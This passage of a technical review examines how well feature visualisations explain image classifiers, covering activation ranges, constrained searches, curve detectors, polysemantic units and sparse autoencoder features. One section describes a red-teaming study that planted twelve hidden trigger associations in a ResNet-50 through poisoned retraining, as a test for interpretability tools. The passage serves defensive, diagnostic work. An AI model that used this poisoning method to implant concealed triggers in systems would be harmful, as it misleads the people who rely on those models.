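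Other papers study separate parts of the activation range. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) looks for a separate description at each level of activation. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) examines photographs that moderately activate an output unit and uses them to find misleading associations the network has learned.

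All three approaches use existing photographs. Making several synthetic images for each unit helps less. In the one-pixel example, searches that start from different light greys all move to white for $f$ but stay where they are for $g$, which is already at its maximum, so the results show that the units differ. But if the flat part of $g$ sloped upwards even slightly, every search would end at white for both units. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ greatly near those peaks.

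### Activations beyond the natural range

The maximum activation may also lie far outside the range that photographs produce. Geirhos and colleagues found that visualisations usually activate units of a standard ResNet-50 much more strongly than any natural image does. A unit's behaviour at such levels may be irrelevant to how the network classifies photographs.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) studies a model of the brain rather than a classifier. The model is a network that predicts how strongly each part of a person's cortex will respond to a video. Bladon and Bent searched for still images that would raise the predicted response of one region above that of the rest of the cortex. For the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, all five searches produced images with eyes, noses or other facial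 features.

The predicted response of this area, in units close to standard deviations of the brain signal, was:

| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image scored about four times as high as the photograph. The exact ratio means little, because it compares the best of five searches with a single photograph that nobody had chosen for its effect on the model. A fairer comparison would use the best of several thousand face photographs. Bladon and Bent also did not measure brain responses, so the result concerns only the predictions of a model trained on natural videos, which may contain nothing like these images.

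The searches recovered something true about the region, since the images contained faces even though the objective did not specify faces. But the size of the response was a poor guide to the content, as the image that looked most like a face did not have the highest predicted response. Allowing colour raised the response only from 0.339 to 0.343 and added a fine texture over the face. Bladon and Bent warn against inferring from such extremes what a brain region encodes.

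A network can produce unusually strong activations for an image that it processes in the usual way. For example, in a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every pixel value doubles every activation, so the rank correlation between the new activations and the original ones is exactly 1. The range of activations and the similarity of processing therefore need separate checks.

### Keeping the search close to photographs

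If visualisations fail the layer-by-layer check because the search wanders too far from photographs, a stronger constraint might fix this. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a photograph $x_0$ and penalises departures from it in an early layer:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[ a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\, \big\|\Phi_\ell(\tau(x)) - \Phi_\ell(\tau(x_0))\big\| \Big].$$

Here $a$ is the activation to increase, $\Phi_\ell$ is the activations of the early layer, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, applied identically to both images. The result looks like the original photograph with the relevant feature exaggerated.

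The paper repeats Geirhos and colleagues' check on the same network, using Pearson correlation and 1,751 altered photographs from 50 classes. Ordinary visualisations again scored poorly. The altered photographs resembled other photographs of their class even more than those photographs resembled one another. The comparison excluded each altered image's starting photograph, which would have inflated the score. With no penalty, the images drifted towards ordinary visualisations. A very strong penalty kept the early layers natural but lowered the similarity in later ones, so an intermediate penalty worked best.

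Part of this success is due to the method itself, because the search starts from natural activations and the penalty keeps it near them. Synthetic images can also score higher than real photographs without being processed more naturally. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part common to the class and an equally variable part specific to that photograph. The activations for any two photographs in the class then have a correlation of 0.5. If the search doubles the common part for one of them, its correlation with the others rises to 0.63. An image with exaggerated cat features can therefore score higher than a real photograph of a cat simply because it has less individual detail relative to those features.

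In a test on 50 units, people chose which of two image patches excited a unit more. They were right 58.4% of the time when the explanation was an altered photograph, 55.9% when it was the patch that excited the unit most, and 50.3% with no explanation. The test put the top patch at a disadvantage by concentrating on cases where it was unlike the image to be explained. Altering a photograph can also add things that were never there. Raising the "school bus" logit turned an iguana into something like a school bus, although the network had detected nothing of the kind in the original. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends showing only the areas that contributed to the original activation.

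VITAL brings synthetic images closer to photographs by matching their activations directly. Görgün and colleagues mapped a late layer's activations for five dog breeds and found that VITAL's images fell inside each breed's cluster of photographs, while the Fourier method's images fell far from every cluster. Because VITAL optimizes for this match, the map is weak evidence that the network uses the same features to classify synthetic images and photographs.

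Similar activations also do not prove that the output depends on them. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) tested dependence in a related problem, which is to find which pixels of a photograph to keep so that the network still gives the original label when a plain background replaces the rest. An unconstrained search found the highest-scoring selections. But when the researchers switched off the channels that had supported the label in the full photograph, these selections kept 79% of their score in one network and 82% in another, compared with 36–46% for established methods. The search had mostly found other channels that led to the same label. Starting from an all-black image, it could also produce a requested label for at least 92.8% of targets in every network tested.

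Zhang and McMillan then blocked every part of the gradient that would push an activation further from its value for the original photograph. The surviving share fell to 36% and 42%, and black images almost never produced the requested label. But the constraint also lowered the label's average probability as pixels were added back, from 0.85 to 0.59 in a ResNet-50. Their method selects pixels rather than making feature visualisations, but the same constraint could be added to a search for an image.

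Adversarial training might achieve something similar without constraining the search. Geirhos and colleagues observed that visualisations and photographs produced more similar ranges of activation in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in a standard one, and that a photograph activated some units more strongly than the visualisation did. Adversarially trained networks might plausibly do better on the layer-by-layer check too, but no published study appears to have applied it to them.

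## Tests with known answers and interventions on the network

A synthetic image can produce natural activations throughout a network without explaining why the network gives a particular label. Two kinds of test come closer to an explanation. In one, researchers plant a flaw in a network and check whether the images help people find it. In the other, they take a unit whose images suggest what it does and examine or alter the computation around it.

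### What a claim about reasoning requires

If a network labels a photograph "dog" because one of its units detects the dog's face, then dogs' faces in photographs must activate the unit, and later layers must use its activation to raise the "dog" logit. Researchers usually test the second condition by switching the unit off and checking whether the logit falls.

Switching off a single unit can give a misleading result. Suppose the "dog" logit is six times the larger of two activations, one for the face and one for fur, and both equal 1. Switching off either unit leaves the logit at 6, so testing the face unit alone would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use it. Switching off both lowers the logit to 0. If the logit is instead three times the sum of the two activations, switching off the face unit lowers it from 6 to 3, but the label changes only if another class scores above 3. It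 is therefore safer to measure the logit as well as the label, and to switch off related units together.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) suggests a more demanding test for circuits, its term for small groups of connected units. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

### Finding planted flaws

In an ordinary network, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so a convincing but wrong image can go unnoticed. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting 12 false associations in a ResNet-50, each linking a trigger to an unrelated label. They did this by training the network for two more passes through ImageNet with a small share of the images altered or relabelled.

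| Kind of trigger | Triggers | How often the trigger produced the planted label |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole photograph | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

Half of the patches and styles worked on any photograph, and the other half each worked only on photographs of one class. For example, the green star changed the label of a wallet to "orangutan". The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little sign of the flaws.

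Casper and colleagues then made images with nine methods, seven from earlier work and two of their own. For each trigger, each method produced 100 images, and participants saw the ten that best met the method's objective. They had to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and a tenth group saw images from all nine.

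No method helped people pick the right trigger more than half the time. Three of the four best methods search for a patch that, when pasted into photographs, makes the classifier give the planted label. Two of these build the patch with an image generator. The third, SNAFUE, looks for pieces of real photographs that produce activations similar to those of such a patch, then keeps the ones that best fool the classifier. The fourth method maximises the logit of the planted label, using a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates.

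The Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* maximised the same logit but was among the least successful approaches, so much of the difference came from how the search represented the image.

Casper and colleagues also doubled the activations of units in the layer before the logits and visualised the ten units that most increased the planted label's logit. This worked less well than visualising the logit itself. They suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across many units, and that images of single units also show a lot that is unrelated to the trigger.

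A correct visualisation of the logit can still miss the flaw. After the training, both cicadas and forks raise the "cicada" logit, so the search can correctly return an image of a cicada.

No method helped people find the style triggers. Showing the images from all nine methods together gave the best overall results, but the improvement was not statistically significant. CLIP did worse than people when it replaced them in the test.

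The synthetic images have one advantage over photographs, because a collection of photographs can reveal a trigger only if the trigger appears in one of them. Even when Casper and colleagues gave 16 saliency methods photographs that contained the planted patches, most struggled to locate a patch better than a simple edge detector did.

Finding an unplanned flaw is probably harder than passing this test, because planted associations tend to be unusually strong and a real investigator has no list of eight options. But the results come from only 12 triggers and may depend on the survey's wording, so Casper and colleagues caution that a method that fails the test may still be useful. They also launched a competition based on the test.

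### How researchers tested the curve detectors

The most thorough check of a feature visualisation concerns ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). The synthetic images for these units suggested that each one responds to curves at a particular orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (*Curve Detectors*, 2020) and Olah and colleagues tested this hypothesis in several ways, each of which could have exposed a different mistake.

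The first evidence came from the visualisations. Repeated searches always produced curves, even when the objective rewarded images that differed from one another. This makes a second, equally strong preference unlikely, but it doesn't show what excites the units more weakly.

Photographs covered the rest of the activation range. The photographs that activated one of the ten units most strongly contained curves like the one in its visualisation. Curves that were too flat or slightly rotated produced weaker activations, and curves facing another way produced the most negative values before the ReLU. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the labels corresponded well to the level of activation.

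The unit is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. To estimate which activations matter most, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the size of an activation by how often it occurs. By this measure, an activation of 10 that occurs 1% of the time counts as much as an activation of 1 that occurs 10% of the time. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The researchers attribute the remaining 45% to noisy images and faint curves missed during the sorting.

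Many of the most exciting photographs showed clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. To find out which part of a photograph was responsible, the researchers used the fact that the unit's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum,

$$h = b + \sum_i w_i a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of a unit in the layer below, $w_i$ its weight and $b$ a constant. Each product $w_i a_i$ is exactly what one lower unit contributes. Images made from these contributions showed curves, including some that were hard to see in the photograph.

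Rotating the photographs tested whether the ten units form a family. As one unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose.

The researchers then used drawings to vary one property at a time, which photographs rarely allow. Simple curves raised the activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour and brightness made little difference. The researchers also drew angles to check whether the units responded to any line in the right direction. An angle excited a unit somewhat when one side lined up with the unit's preferred curve, but rounding off the corner increased the response. One weakness the drawings revealed was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

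The weights provided evidence about how the curve detectors work that images cannot provide. Each curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the layer below, arranged along the path of its preferred curve, and negative weights from detectors for opposing curves. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second major cause of activation, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights. In the next layer, units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors as expected.

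In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built replacements for InceptionV1's curve detectors by setting all the weights by hand. On drawn curves, the replacements behaved approximately like the originals over a range of sizes and orientations, but they worked less well with varied colours and textures. This result shows that the proposed method is enough to detect curves, but the evidence that InceptionV1 uses it comes from the original weights.

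Together these tests support claims about what excites the units, how the network computes their activations, and where the activations go next. They are weaker evidence about labels. None of the seven arguments Olah and colleagues list for the curve detectors involves switching the units off and measuring the effect on the network's classifications.

Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basics of the ten units at first glance, but the work took months instead of the week they had expected.

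### Units that respond to several things

Curve detectors are an unusually favourable case because a single image can show most of what excites each detector. Another InceptionV1 unit responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. A single search may find only one of these, and someone who saw only the car would not expect the unit to respond to cats.

A unit can also have several preferred inputs that belong together. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. Separate groups of units in earlier layers detect left-facing and right-facing heads, and the two groups suppress each other before both feed into this unit. Its synthetic image has an impossible geometry, but photographs confirm that it responds to dogs' heads. Photographs also showed that another unit detects the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. It had seemed to respond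 to an upward curve and, less strongly, to two other orientations.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues attributed units like the cat-and-car unit to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading some of them over several units. They rejected the idea that the cat-and-car unit responds to something cats and cars have in common. They pointed to a car detector whose output went mainly to units for dogs in the next layer.

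For example, suppose one unit responds to poodles, another responds to beagles, and both respond to cars. Their activations $(a, b)$ are $(1, 0)$ for a poodle, $(0, 1)$ for a beagle and $(1, 1)$ for a car. A later unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ outputs 1 for the car and 0 for either dog, so the network can still recover the car.

In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) withdraws this interpretation because no later unit in InceptionV1 reads the combination that was supposed to encode the car. Cammarata now attributes the confusing units in the network's late layers to flaws in its design. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata judged 99–100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret. Retraining the original design still produced confusing units in the late layers, so this result does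 not show that a single image is a reliable guide to the original network.

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape found in both. The methods used for the curve detectors could test this. If the explanation is right, a plain drawing of a V should excite the unit, and removing the V from a photograph of a car should reduce the unit's response. The report also quotes critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

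Much of the recent evidence for clearer units comes from language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. The figure also depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a computation through neurons takes no more components than tracing it through sparse autoencoder features.

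In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a language model's output and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel. The low rate does not rule out a neuron that responds to cats in one input and cars in another, which would make a feature visualisation misleading.

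Evidence from image classifiers is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, explain AlexNet's activations more completely and more understandably than single neurons do. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers. The autoencoders revealed more curve detectors, which filled gaps in the range of orientations, and separated some mixed units into simpler features.

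Sparse autoencoder features need checking as well. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe a feature from some images and then predict the feature's activations on other images. They scored the predictions and checked this score in a user study. The usual measures of how interpretable such features are did not correlate with the score or with one another.

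### Where a feature is active and what causes it

Researchers often interpret a sparse autoencoder feature by looking at the parts of an image where it is most active. In a vision transformer, other parts may have caused the activation, because each layer mixes information from across the image. Suppose 70% of the signal from some pills moves to a background patch and 30% stays in the patch showing the pills. A feature that detects this signal will be more than twice as active on the background patch as on the pill patch, although removing the pills would eliminate the activation in both.

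Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found such features in CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer. One that they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of floor, but it depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image. To find the cause, they traced the feature's activation back through the network and estimated how much each image patch had contributed.

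They checked these estimates with insertion tests. Starting from a blank image, they added patches of the original photograph one at a time and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. It returned much faster when they began with the patches with the highest estimated contributions than with those where the feature was most active. Ordering patches by estimated contribution worked better across the network's layers, and slightly better even for features that are active in the same place as their cause.

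Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features with a displaced cause were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. With only 100 features per layer, that figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and deciding which features to count was partly subjective. Most features were therefore active near their cause, but someone who looks only at where a feature is active cannot tell which are the exceptions. The problem also affects editing methods such as RecSAEI, which change a feature only where it is most active.

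An insertion test gives stronger evidence of cause than a map of activations, because it changes the input and measures the result. But a few patches on a blank background look very different from a photograph, so the network may process them differently. Removing the same patches from an otherwise intact photograph would be a useful second check. Neither test shows whether the network's output depends on the feature.
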